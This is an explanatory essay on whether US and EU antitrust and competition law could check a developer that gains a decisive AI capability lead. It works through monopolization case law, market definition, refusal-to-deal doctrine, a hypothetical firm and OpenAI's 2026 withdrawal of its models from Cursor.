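# Whether Antitrust Law Can Check a Firm That Gains a Decisive AI Capability Lead

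## What a decisive AI lead is and what antitrust law does

Antitrust law prohibits monopolization, cartels and harmful mergers. Outside the United States it is usually called competition law, and more than 130 foreign agencies enforce it, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guide to the antitrust laws. American courts have applied statutes from 1890 and 1914 to steel, oil and computer operating systems. Whether those statutes, or their European counterparts, could restrain the maker of an unusually powerful AI system is a much newer question.

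Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. One of them might pull so far ahead of the others that its lead turns into lasting economic, political or military power. Antitrust law is an obvious possible check on such a company, since governments have used it against powerful private firms for over a century. But it is an awkward fit, because a typical case requires a market, a firm with power in that market and some wrongdoing. A company could have an alarming lead in AI even if a prosecutor could prove none of these.

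### Lead, dominance and entrenched power

A capability lead is the technical gap between what one developer's best AI system can do and what the next developer's can do. It can exist inside a laboratory before any customer has seen the product. Dominance, the European term for what American courts call monopoly power, is durable power to raise prices or exclude rivals in a market. Entrenched power outlasts the lead that produced it because rivals, courts or voters can no longer remove it.

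A capability lead, market dominance, and the lasting advantages a lead brings can each exist without the others. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use has a lead but no sales of that model, and so no market share to measure. A firm whose models are only as good as everyone else's can still dominate if its customers find it too hard to switch. A company that loses its lead may keep advantages it gained from it, such as long contracts or a place inside government computer systems. Antitrust law applies to dominance, so an authority worried about a lead has to find a market in which the lead gives the developer power over prices or rivals, or is about to.

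The idea of a decisive lead comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, points out that the notion is relative, because a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to destroy, because a dominant power might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

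From here on, a *decisive capability lead* means an advantage in AI capability large enough that rivals and governments could no longer effectively resist the firm that holds it. The firm need not dominate the world, because it has escaped the law once it can defy a court order or prevent courts from issuing one. As in Bostrom's notion, whether a lead is decisive depends on whom the firm faces. A given model might put its owner beyond the reach of a small state with poor cyber defences but leave it well within the reach of a large one.

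Under this definition, a firm with a decisive lead could ignore antitrust orders, because those orders are acts of government and governments could not effectively resist the firm. Antitrust law can therefore matter only before a firm gains such a lead, by preventing a lead from becoming decisive or a smaller lead from becoming entrenched power.

### What the statutes forbid

American antitrust law rests on the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts of 1914. Congress wrote them in general terms and, as the FTC explains, left the courts to decide case by case which practices are illegal.

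Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would ban almost any contract, even a two-person partnership, so the Supreme Court long ago limited it to unreasonable restraints. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

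Section 1 applies only where two or more parties agree on something. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that a developer that decides alone to pause work on a dangerous model runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement, but developers that sign a contract to pause together might face *per se* condemnation for agreeing to restrict output. The rule can therefore hinder rivals that want to slow down together, while a company that is already ahead can stay ahead without any agreement with its rivals. Section 1 could still apply to the leader's exclusive deals with suppliers or customers.

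Section 2 targets single firms. It prohibits monopolization, attempts to monopolize and conspiracies to monopolize. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) divides monopolization into two elements. The firm must have monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60% together with substantial barriers to entry. It must also have engaged in exclusionary conduct, which means shutting rivals out by some means other than a better product or sharper business sense. Holding a monopoly is not in itself an offence. Judges developed this rule over decades, and a leading AI developer would invoke it.

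Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions that "may" substantially weaken competition or push the market towards monopoly. Because of the word "may", the government can act on a forecast, before any harm has happened. To make the forecast, the agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, which yields an index of 2,800. If the smallest firm merged with one of the others, the shares would be 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index would rise by 600 to 3,400. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal if it takes the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, so this one would be presumed illegal unless the companies could rebut the presumption, for instance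 by showing that new firms would enter the market.

But Section 7 applies only to acquisitions. If the largest of the four firms increased its market share from 30% to 40% by building a better product, Section 7 would not apply, even though the market would become more concentrated. It also would not apply to a developer that pulled ahead through its own research, though it could apply to one that pulled ahead by buying a rival.

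Section 5 of the FTC Act, which only the FTC enforces, bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has interpreted the phrase to cover every violation of the Sherman Act and some other practices that violate its spirit. That makes Section 5 the most flexible of the American antitrust provisions, at least in principle.

European Union law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Under the treaty text in *Common Rules on Competition Taxation and Approximation of Laws* (2023), republished by the Croatian competition agency (AZTN), however, an agreement is exempt if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions, and does not let the parties eliminate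 competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* lists examples of abuse, including unfair prices and "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers".

On 3 September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its first full guidelines on how dominant firms may not exclude rivals. The *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) start from a position close to the American one, that a company may become dominant on its own merits, "in particular its skills and abilities". Once dominant, however, it has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The Commission does not have to prove that rivals actually left the market or that consumers suffered. According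 to *Adoption Of The Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuses Under Article 102 TFEU*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, conduct generally breaks the rule if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals, provided the alleged effects are more than hypothetical.

### Relevant market and market power

Section 2 and Article 102 both depend on power in a market, so applying them requires defining that market. The relevant market is the set of products and places that are close enough substitutes to be judged together. The European Commission's factsheet *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) defines the product market as all products that customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, price and intended use, and the geographic market as the area in which conditions of competition are much the same.

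Much antitrust litigation is about where a market's boundaries lie. Suppose a company sells 70% of the ready-mix concrete within an hour's drive of a city but only 3% of the country's. A builder pouring a foundation there cannot use timber or asphalt instead, and concrete from a plant 300 kilometres away would harden in the truck. The relevant market is therefore ready-mix concrete near the city, and the company's share is 70%. If its lawyers persuaded a judge that the market was building materials nationwide, its share would be close to zero and the case against it would fail.

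A 70% share does not by itself show that the company has market power. If it raises its price by a tenth and a competitor can truck in a mobile plant within weeks and undercut it, the increase will not last. The increase will last if the city refuses permits for new plants, and the 70% share then does reflect market power. A railway company with very large orders might still resist the increase by threatening to build its own plant. Authorities consider all of this, though they use shares as a first filter. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%, and under its 2026 guidelines a share of 50% or more, held over time, can by itself be evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. Even below 40%, the Commission may find dominance where, for example, customers depend on the company or competitors cannot expand.

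Markets are harder to define in AI. Berin, Suzor and Cerione note in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* that courts might look at models, chips, cloud computing or all of them as one integrated stack, and that this choice will have much influence on who wins. Many AI products are also free or cheap, which weakens the price test that works well for concrete. Market share measures sales, so it would barely reflect a model that a developer had never put on sale, however capable the model was.

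### Who enforces the law, and what they can order

In the United States, federal agencies, states and private parties can all enforce antitrust law. The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) brings cases in federal court, where a judge decides, and only it can bring criminal charges. The FTC can also go to federal court in some circumstances, or it can use its own procedure, in which an administrative law judge hears the evidence and the losing side may appeal to the commissioners. The case can then go to a federal court of appeals and finally to the Supreme Court. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private companies and individuals file most antitrust suits, and those who win can collect three times their damages.

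Many government cases end in a consent order, in which the company agrees to stop a practice without admitting that it broke the law. Otherwise the FTC can issue a cease-and-desist order, and a court can grant an injunction, including a preliminary one that delays a merger until the FTC has examined it. A court can also order a monopolist to sell part of its business. Criminal penalties under the Sherman Act reach $100 million for a company, or twice the gain or loss if that is more, and ten years in prison for an individual. The DOJ normally reserves criminal charges for clear, intentional violations such as price fixing, so a developer accused of excluding its rivals would almost certainly face a civil case.

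The European Commission both investigates cases and decides them. After an investigation, it may send the company a statement of objections. The company can then read the non-confidential file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The commissioners adopt the decision as a body. National authorities in the member states can apply the same two articles. The company can challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only.

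A fine starts at up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the product, multiplied by the number of years the abuse lasted, and cannot exceed 10% of the company's total annual turnover. For a firm that sold €1 billion of the product a year and broke the law for five years, the starting amount would be up to €1.5 billion. If its total annual turnover were €10 billion, the cap would reduce this to €1 billion. The Commission can instead accept binding promises from the company, without finding that it broke the law or fining it.

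Antitrust investigations and merger reviews differ greatly in speed. The European Commission's antitrust investigations have no legal time limit, as it confirms in its *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026), which explains its procedures to an international network of competition agencies. The Commission must decide on a merger within 25 working days of notification and, if it opens an in-depth inquiry, within a further 90. Extensions can bring the total to 160 working days, about seven and a half months, excluding informal talks before notification and rare suspensions of the clock. In antitrust cases with a risk of "serious and irreparable harm", the Commission can impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind the company during the investigation.

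### Three questions

Whether antitrust law can check a firm with a growing AI lead depends first on whether the law applies to that lead. Court judgments are the strongest evidence because they bind or at least guide later courts, but most of them concern other industries. Legal scholars and practitioners apply these judgments to things an AI developer might do, but their conclusions remain untested until a court rules on them. The actions of competition authorities in AI markets show where officials believe the law applies, but an open investigation does not prove them right.

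Monopolization cases take years. Past cases show how many, though none involved a technology moving as fast as AI. Measurements of AI progress can show how quickly capability grows and how long past leads lasted, but not whether the next lead will follow the same pattern. Economic models can help with that question, within the limits of their assumptions. A slow court may do little harm if rivals can fast-follow, which means reaching the leader's earlier capability soon afterwards and at much lower cost. But if a lead helps the leader get further ahead, the judgment may come too late to matter. Some laws also let an authority act in advance or without proof of wrongdoing. Comparing legal systems can establish which authorities have these powers, but seldom how well the powers would work against an AI developer.

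Finally, even if antitrust law reached the lead in time, it might not address the political or military power that the lead could bring. The FTC describes the purpose of the American statutes as protecting competition "for the benefit of consumers", and the Congressional Research Service reports that social and political goals have little influence on how courts decide cases today. European law gives such goals slightly more room. The Commission cites a 2022 judgment on Google's Android system in which the General Court held that consumers' interest in having more than one source of information online also served "plurality in a democratic society". But that case concerned a phone operating system and its apps, not a company that could sway an election or outmatch an army. History and political theory can show what lawmakers once hoped antitrust would do about private political power, and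 whether it did, but judges are not bound to revive those goals. Courts have also not dealt with a company whose AI gave it military power of its own, so evidence on that question has to come from the wording of the law and from scenario studies, which trace step by step how a lead might turn into control. A good scenario can show which safeguard would have to work first, and by when, but not how likely the scenario is.

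## What judges have said about a monopoly won with a better product

Judges in the United States and the European Union agree that a company may legally become a monopolist by making a better product. They differ on how large a market share amounts to a monopoly, what a monopolist may charge and how carefully it must behave. A frontier AI developer that had pulled ahead through its own research would rely on these judgments. Google similarly argues that it earned its position in its appeal against a 2024 ruling that it monopolized internet search. But the judges' main reason for protecting winners assumes that the rewards of winning fade over time.

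### How large a share counts

The usual American guide to market share comes from *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a case against Alcoa, then the only company in the country making aluminium from ore. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, decided the case in place of the Supreme Court, which did not have the six eligible justices it needed. The opinion therefore carries more weight than an appeals court's usually would.

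Alcoa's market share depended on which aluminum was counted. The trial judge counted recycled scrap as competition, left out the metal that Alcoa made into its own products, and got 33%. Adding that metal back raised the share to about 64%, and also leaving out the scrap raised it to more than 90%. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, chose the highest figure because the scrap came from metal Alcoa had once sold, and he reasoned that the company could allow for its return when deciding how much to produce. He wrote that a share above 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little.

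Hand counted the ingot Alcoa used itself toward its market share because every product Alcoa made from it reduced demand for other producers' ingot. A prosecutor could make the same argument against an AI developer that kept its best model in-house and used it to write software for sale, since each program sold might reduce demand for rival models. The argument would not work against a developer that used the model only for research and sold nothing made with it.

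### Winning and excluding

Hand gave two answers on whether a monopoly is illegal in itself, and lawyers still quote both. He wrote that Congress "forbad all" trusts, good and bad, and he did not think it an excuse that Alcoa had earned only about 10% a year on its capital over half a century. But he also wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". He thought it unfair to punish a company that had a monopoly "thrust upon it", for instance because the market had room for only one efficient plant, or because the company had outlasted its rivals by "superior skill, foresight and industry".

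Alcoa still lost. Patents had protected it until 1909, and illegal agreements had helped it until 1912, when it accepted a court decree against them. From then until 1934 it raised its output from less than 42 million pounds a year to about 327 million and remained the country's only producer. Hand was willing to assume that the company had behaved honestly in that period. He still thought it had excluded rivals by having new capacity ready each time demand grew, when "nothing compelled it to keep doubling and redoubling its capacity". A court that applied this reasoning today could condemn an AI developer merely for ordering data centres before its competitors did.

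In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the two elements of the offence their present wording. The firm must have monopoly power, and it must have acquired or kept that power wilfully, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A leading AI developer's lawyers would probably start with that phrase, but the Court did not have to decide how far the exception for a superior product reaches. Grinnell controlled three alarm companies with 87% of the national market for the burglar and fire alarm services that insurers accredited. Those companies had bought 30 other businesses, divided territories by contract and used prices to hold off newcomers, so the Court found that the question of wilfulness presented "no major problem".

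### The right to a head start

The Second Circuit's *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979) involved a real invention. Kodak sold more than 80% of the country's film and most of its amateur cameras. In March 1972 it announced the Pocket Instamatic, a small camera that took a new size of film. Berkey Photo, which made cameras and developed film, had paid Kodak $60,000 for technical details and received less than two months' notice. The first rival camera shipped around Christmas. Berkey's own came out in late 1973, with defects that the judges blamed on hasty design. Kodak kept at least half of all sales in the new format until 1976.

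Berkey argued that a company dominating both film and cameras had to tell other camera makers about new formats early enough for them to compete on equal terms from the start. A jury agreed and awarded it $15.25 million, before trebling, for lost camera sales. The appeals judges overturned that award. They wrote that the first firm to design a new format, "even a monopolist", "has a right to the lead time that follows from its success". They reasoned that inventors would have less reason to take the risk of research if they had to share the results. They also doubted that any company could know in advance how much detail it had to disclose, or at what stage of its research.

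Kodak also did not have to prove that its product was better. Eight days before the launch, its engineers had listed eleven problems with the new film, which at first had a shorter shelf life than the old one but a finer grain. The judges declined to decide which film was better because customers wanted different things. They said the market's response was the only workable test, as long as customers could choose freely. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could claim to have competed on the merits without proving that its model was better on benchmarks.

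The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) names Alcoa and Berkey Photo as the two opinions that have shaped the American approach to monopolization. In Berkey Photo (1979), the Second Circuit cut back Alcoa, finding Judge Hand's "thrust upon" test unworkable as a rule of law and following Grinnell instead. It also said a lawful monopolist may build a large, efficient factory, which greatly weakens Hand's objection to Alcoa's expansion. But the judges agreed with the trial court that such a monopolist is "tolerated but not cherished". It may not use its power to tighten its hold on the market, for example through predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out rivals) or exclusive buying arrangements.

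Berkey Photo is probably the best precedent a leading AI developer has. The judges accepted that a firm may normally keep an invention secret for as long as it likes. But they had in mind rivals who would start to catch up once the product was on sale, and anyone could buy a Pocket Instamatic and take it apart. If a developer kept its strongest model inside the company, rivals would have nothing to examine. The rule would still protect the secret, but the situation would be a poor match for the one the judges had in mind.

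A court can take away a company's head start as a remedy for other conduct. Kodak had earlier refused to supply film for rivals' camera formats, and the judges in Berkey Photo thought that if Berkey had still been making cameras, it might have been able to demand early access to new formats to undo the damage. As a caution, they cited a 1947 case about titanium pigments, in which the Supreme Court upheld compulsory patent licences against two companies that had broken the law but refused to make them hand over all their technical knowledge. When the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review Berkey Photo in 1980, an opinion published with the refusal called the idea of requiring a company to disclose its plans to a competitor before launch "difficult to fathom".

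### Attempts to monopolize

Section 2 also covers attempts to gain a monopoly, so a prosecutor need not wait until a firm has one. The law firm Steptoe, writing about AI, says the offence covers conduct that may not have succeeded yet but poses a significant and current threat to competition. That sounds suited to a lead that is still growing, but what the plaintiff has to prove makes such a case difficult.

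The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Spectrum Sports, Inc. v. McQuillan* (1993). According to the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association, the McQuillans' business failed after a manufacturer chose a single national distributor, co-owned by the son of the manufacturer's president. The trial judge let the jury infer both an intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success from unfair conduct alone. The Supreme Court rejected this and required a plaintiff to prove exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. The Court explained that proving the last of these requires an inquiry into the market and the defendant's economic power in it. It worried that a looser rule would discourage hard competition.

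If the head of an AI company wrote to colleagues that he meant to take over the whole industry, the message would be good evidence of intent. But it would not prove attempted monopolization unless the company had also done something exclusionary and was close to a monopoly in some definable market.

An AI lead might also spread into many industries at once without producing a monopoly in any of them. In 1979 the court in Berkey Photo held that a firm broke the law if it used monopoly power in one market to gain an advantage in another, even if it never came close to monopolizing the second. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 2004. A plaintiff must now also show a dangerous probability of monopoly in the second market, so a developer could use its strength in AI models to win a modest share of twenty other markets without committing this offence.

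### How courts separate skill from exclusion

Grinnell requires exclusionary conduct, but the justices did not say how to recognize it. American courts usually follow *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001), in which the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on how Microsoft had protected its near-monopoly in personal computer operating systems. Its test works in steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the monopolist's act harmed the competitive process and thereby consumers. Harm to a competitor is not enough.
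2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the monopolist may offer a procompetitive justification, such as a product that works better or costs less.
3. The plaintiff may then try to rebut the justification, for instance by showing that it is a pretext.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

Throughout, the court looks mainly at the effect of the conduct, and considers intent only as evidence of what that effect was likely to be.

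Sun Microsystems invented Java, a programming language whose programs could run on many operating systems. Microsoft wrote its own software for running Java programs on Windows. Its version was faster than Sun's but incompatible with it. The judges held that this was lawful. But Microsoft had also misled programmers into thinking that its Java tools would produce programs that ran on other systems, when some of them would run properly only on Windows. The judges found no justification for this deception and condemned it.

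A better AI model would normally pass this test at the first step, because losing customers to a better product harms rivals but not competition. The test would matter for anything else the developer did to stay ahead. The Microsoft judges found it enough that Java and the Netscape browser were emerging threats and that Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its continued power. The government did not have to prove that either product would eventually have displaced Windows. A prosecutor could therefore act to protect a small AI laboratory without proving that it would have caught up.

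### European judgments on dominance

The principles in the Commission's 2026 guidelines come from older judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Post Danmark* (2012), a dispute over the Danish postal company's low prices, the Court accepted that a firm may become dominant on its merits and added that EU law does not aim to keep less efficient competitors in business.

The "special responsibility" of a dominant company goes back to *Michelin* (1983), a case about a tyre maker's discounts to dealers. The Court held that a finding of dominance is not a reproach, but the responsibility applies whatever the reasons for the dominance. A company that became dominant through a superior product therefore still has it. An American court applying *Grinnell* asks how the monopolist got or kept its power, and a superior product can be a complete answer.

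That duty also applies at a lower market share. The Commission's 50% guide comes from *AKZO* (1991). Steptoe notes that the same share may not be enough for a completed monopolization offence in the United States. An AI developer with 55% of a market would probably have special duties in Europe, while an American prosecutor would have to overcome Hand's doubts that even 60% is enough, or bring a case for attempted monopolization.

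The treaty's ban on unfair prices has no counterpart in American monopolization law. In *United Brands* (1978), a case about bananas, the Court said a price is excessive if it bears no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. An authority can compare the price with the cost and then ask whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The Commission lost that part of the case because it had not proved its claim. The calculation would be harder for a frontier model, because most of the cost comes before the first sale and there may be no comparable product. A price cap also might do nothing about a developer's lead, since a company that wanted power more than profit could charge very little and gain customers by doing so.

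### Why judges spare the winner

Hand's first concern was fairness. Monopolizing is a crime as well as a civil wrong, and he did not think Congress meant to make criminals of people who gained a monopoly by accident. By 1979 the Second Circuit put more weight on incentives. If the leading company were punished for further success, the judges wrote, antitrust law would produce the sloth it was supposed to prevent.

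The strongest statement came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A New York law firm claimed that Verizon, the local telephone monopolist, had broken section 2 by giving rival phone companies poor access to its network. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that merely having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is not unlawful and is "an important element of the free-market system". He reasoned that the chance to charge such prices, "at least for a short period", attracts talent and encourages the risk-taking that leads to innovation. He also warned against "false positives", cases in which a court mistakes hard competition for exclusion and so discourages other companies from competing hard.

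Verizon, however, owed its monopoly to an exclusive local franchise it had inherited, so Scalia's remarks about innovation went well beyond the facts. The justices also relied on the regulators who already supervised Verizon's dealings with its rivals and had made it pay $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the other phone companies. Where no regulatory scheme serves the function of antitrust, Scalia wrote, the benefits of antitrust are worth "its sometimes considerable disadvantages". No American agency supervises AI developers' dealings with their competitors in this way, so a prosecutor has some room to argue that the caution in Trinko should carry less weight in an AI case.

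### When the prize is lasting power

The incentive argument looks weaker if the winner's power may never end. Suppose a product would earn its maker $10 billion a year forever. To an investor who discounts future money at 10% a year, that income is worth $100 billion today, of which only about $15 billion comes from the years after the twentieth. A rule that ended the monopoly after twenty years would therefore remove about 15% of the reward and prevent the power from lasting. At a discount rate of 3%, the later years would make up more than half of the total, but people who put money into risky technology usually demand high returns. A founder who wanted the power for its own sake would lose more, but few, if any, judges seem to have thought antitrust law should encourage that motive.

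Patents already give inventors a monopoly for a limited time. Alcoa's founding patent gave it a legal monopoly for 17 years, after which anyone could use the process. Inventors accept that limit and go on inventing. Scalia's opinion for the Supreme Court also suggests a limit, since it defended monopoly prices "at least for a short period", partly because they attract able competitors. High prices can't do that if nobody can enter the market. Hand, writing for the Second Circuit in 1945, reported a widespread belief that unchallenged economic power "deadens initiative". If that is right, a permanent winner would be a poor source of further innovation.

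Defenders of the rule reasonably reply that an inventor knows when a patent will expire, but nobody knows when a court will decide that a lead has become permanent. An AI developer would have to guess, perhaps years ahead, when its success would become an offence, and it might hold back a useful model to be safe. Judges would have to guess too, and would sometimes break up or restrain a company whose rivals were about to overtake it. It is also unclear what a judge could order, since antitrust remedies are meant to stop illegal conduct and undo its effects, and here there would be no illegal conduct. In Trinko, the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that judges could set the terms on which a monopolist must share its advantages, a job it compared to central planning.

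The critics seem to be right about incentives, because the prospect of permanent power adds little to what most investors need. The defenders have a stronger argument about courts, because a judge deciding one case after the event cannot announce a limit in advance, as lawmakers do in patent law. Scalia made a similar distinction between the Sherman Act, which "seeks merely to prevent unlawful monopolization", and the telecommunications law of 1996, in which Congress set out to eliminate the local phone monopolies themselves. Proposals for no-fault powers would extend the 1996 law's approach to other industries.

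### What no court has decided

Under the current American rule, a developer that became a monopolist only by building better models would very probably not have violated section 2. The judgments are much weaker evidence of how a court would treat a decisive capability lead, because no court has seen one. Of the American cases discussed here, only Berkey Photo and the Java part of Microsoft protected an actual technical advance, and both concerned ordinary commercial products. Kodak was about nine months ahead of the first rival camera, and nobody suggested that it could use its lead to defy a court.

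The rule has also changed before. In 1948 the Supreme Court said that monopoly power, even if lawfully acquired, "may itself constitute an evil" under section 2, and the judges in Berkey Photo still quoted that sentence in 1979. A judge who wanted to restrain a lawful but permanent monopoly could cite it, but she would have to explain why Grinnell and Trinko did not bar the restraint. Only the Supreme Court or Congress can change the rule in those cases.

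## Which acts of a leading AI developer could break the law

Courts allow a monopoly won with a better product, so a prosecutor who wanted to restrain a leading AI developer would have to challenge something else it did. A hypothetical company, Leadco, illustrates which acts might break the law. Its best model is 18 months ahead of any rival's. Leadco keeps that model for its own use and sells a weaker one that is about as good as its competitors' best. The weaker model earns half of what software companies spend on access to AI models. Leadco uses the stronger model to develop products for twenty other markets, from accounting software to drug design. It has also reserved 40% of the world's supply of advanced AI chips for the next two years. It has bought no competitors, so merger law does not apply.

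A 50% share held for some years could establish dominance in the EU, but probably not monopoly power in the United States. To test Leadco's conduct under both laws, suppose its share later grows to 70% and an American court accepts that it has monopoly power over model access.

### The model that is never sold

Authorities often define a market by asking whether a single seller of the product could profitably raise its price by about 5%, or whether too many customers would switch to something else. Leadco does not sell its best model, so the test has no price to start from. A prosecutor would have to look for market power in a related market. The models Leadco sells access to are no better than its rivals', and its shares of accounting software and the other new markets may be small for years. American agencies have sometimes treated research itself as a field of competition, mostly when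 two companies with similar research programmes wanted to merge, but Leadco is ahead in its own research and is not merging with anyone.

*Trinko* is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court stressed that the services Verizon's rivals wanted were not sold to the public and existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". Leadco could argue that its best model is also internal and not sold to the public.

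European law is a little more accommodating. In *IMS Health* (2004), a dispute over a map that divided Germany into areas for reporting drug sales, the Court of Justice accepted that a "potential" or "hypothetical" market is enough if other companies cannot do business without the product and actually want to buy it. The Commission could therefore find that a market exists for an unsold model, but it would have to prove that rivals could not do business without it.

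Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose measuring conduct instead of defining a market. They would look at whether other companies' products depend on a developer's AI service, whether the developer competes with those products, and whether it can make the service worse for them. This test would help with Leadco's weaker model but not with the one it keeps to itself, because no outside product depends on that model.

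### Refusing to supply a rival

American companies may generally choose whom they deal with, so Leadco could usually refuse to sell a competitor access to its best model. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which Slawson recounts in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*. A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen withdrew from a joint pass it had long offered with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, and even refused vouchers it could have redeemed for full value. The Supreme Court thought a jury could conclude that the company had given up short-term profit to weaken a smaller competitor.

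Later judges kept the exception narrow. In the FTC's case against Facebook, the court required first that the monopolist had dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit, before it stopped. Second, the monopolist must still sell the same product to similar customers. Third, the refusal must make no business sense except as a way to exclude competitors, so that a predatory motive is the "only conceivable rationale". Leadco has never sold its best model to anyone, so a rival suing for access to it would fail the first requirement.

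A customer of the weaker model would have a stronger claim, but it would probably still fail. Slawson gives the example of a dominant cloud company that stops supplying computing power to AI developers. If the company has spare capacity and keeps supplying only one favoured customer, the plaintiff should win. If it moves the capacity to its own AI division and its model improves substantially, the company should win. If the model barely improves, the company would probably still win under the *Facebook* approach, because it can name a conceivable reason for the move.

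Critics think this focus on sacrificed profit misses many harmful refusals. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2022) develops this objection at length. Suppose Leadco earns $2 from each user of a rival's app that runs on its model, and $5 from each user of its own app. If it cuts off the rival and half of the rival's users move to Leadco, it loses $2 and gains an average of $2.50 for each of the rival's former users. The refusal excludes a competitor and immediately raises Leadco's profit, so a court would find no sacrifice.

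Enforcers have also argued that defendants make too much of *Trinko*. In a speech, Kades, then a deputy assistant attorney general at the DOJ, compared the decision to the Wizard of Oz, who looks powerful only until someone pulls back the curtain. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter 2026), a set of slides by a former head of the Antitrust Division, relies on three appeals court decisions from 2020 to 2024. In one, *Viamedia*, Comcast argued that duty-to-deal claims had not survived *Trinko*, and the judges replied that "*Trinko* itself said just the opposite". But all three decisions only allowed a case to continue.

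In 2026, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Apple, which had stopped sharing heart-rate data from an older algorithm with the maker of a competing app. The Network Law Review notes that the judges seemed to recognize two exceptions to the general rule, one for past profitable dealing and one for "essential facilities", while other courts accept only the first. An essential facility is something that a monopolist controls and competitors need but cannot practically duplicate. An unmatched AI model fits that description quite well, but the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognized the doctrine. Rivals would also struggle to argue that Leadco's model was essential if they were likely to build an equivalent within 18 months.

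European courts start from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger competitor to carry its paper on the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. The Court of Justice said a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable to the publisher. The publisher would have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a newspaper as large as its rival's, not just that it was too small to afford one itself. By analogy, a competitor seeking access to Leadco's model would have to show that even a company of Leadco's size could not build a comparable one. That argument becomes stronger as the lead grows, but if nobody could ever match the model, Leadco might soon be able to ignore a court order to provide access.

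The Court relaxed the rule in February 2025. Google had refused to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen, and the Italian competition authority fined it about €102 million. The Court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies to use, refusing access can be an abuse even if the app could survive without it. It is enough that the platform makes the app more attractive. The company may still refuse for technical reasons or to protect the platform's security. Leadco built its weaker model's interface for outsiders, so cutting off an app maker might well fall under this ruling. *Bronner* would probably still govern access to its best model.

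### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 came close to this situation. Cursor is a coding tool whose users can choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide Astra, its forthcoming model. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that he admitted xAI had trained its models on output from OpenAI's models.

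Some of the *Aspen Skiing* conditions were present. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years and was still selling to other customers. It also had its own coding product, Codex. IDC, a market research firm, argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon. But OpenAI gave a reason supported by evidence, which would probably be enough under the *Facebook* approach.

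A prosecutor would also have had trouble showing harm. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but he also said its models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that users could still have reached those models with their own accounts or through cloud services. Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor.

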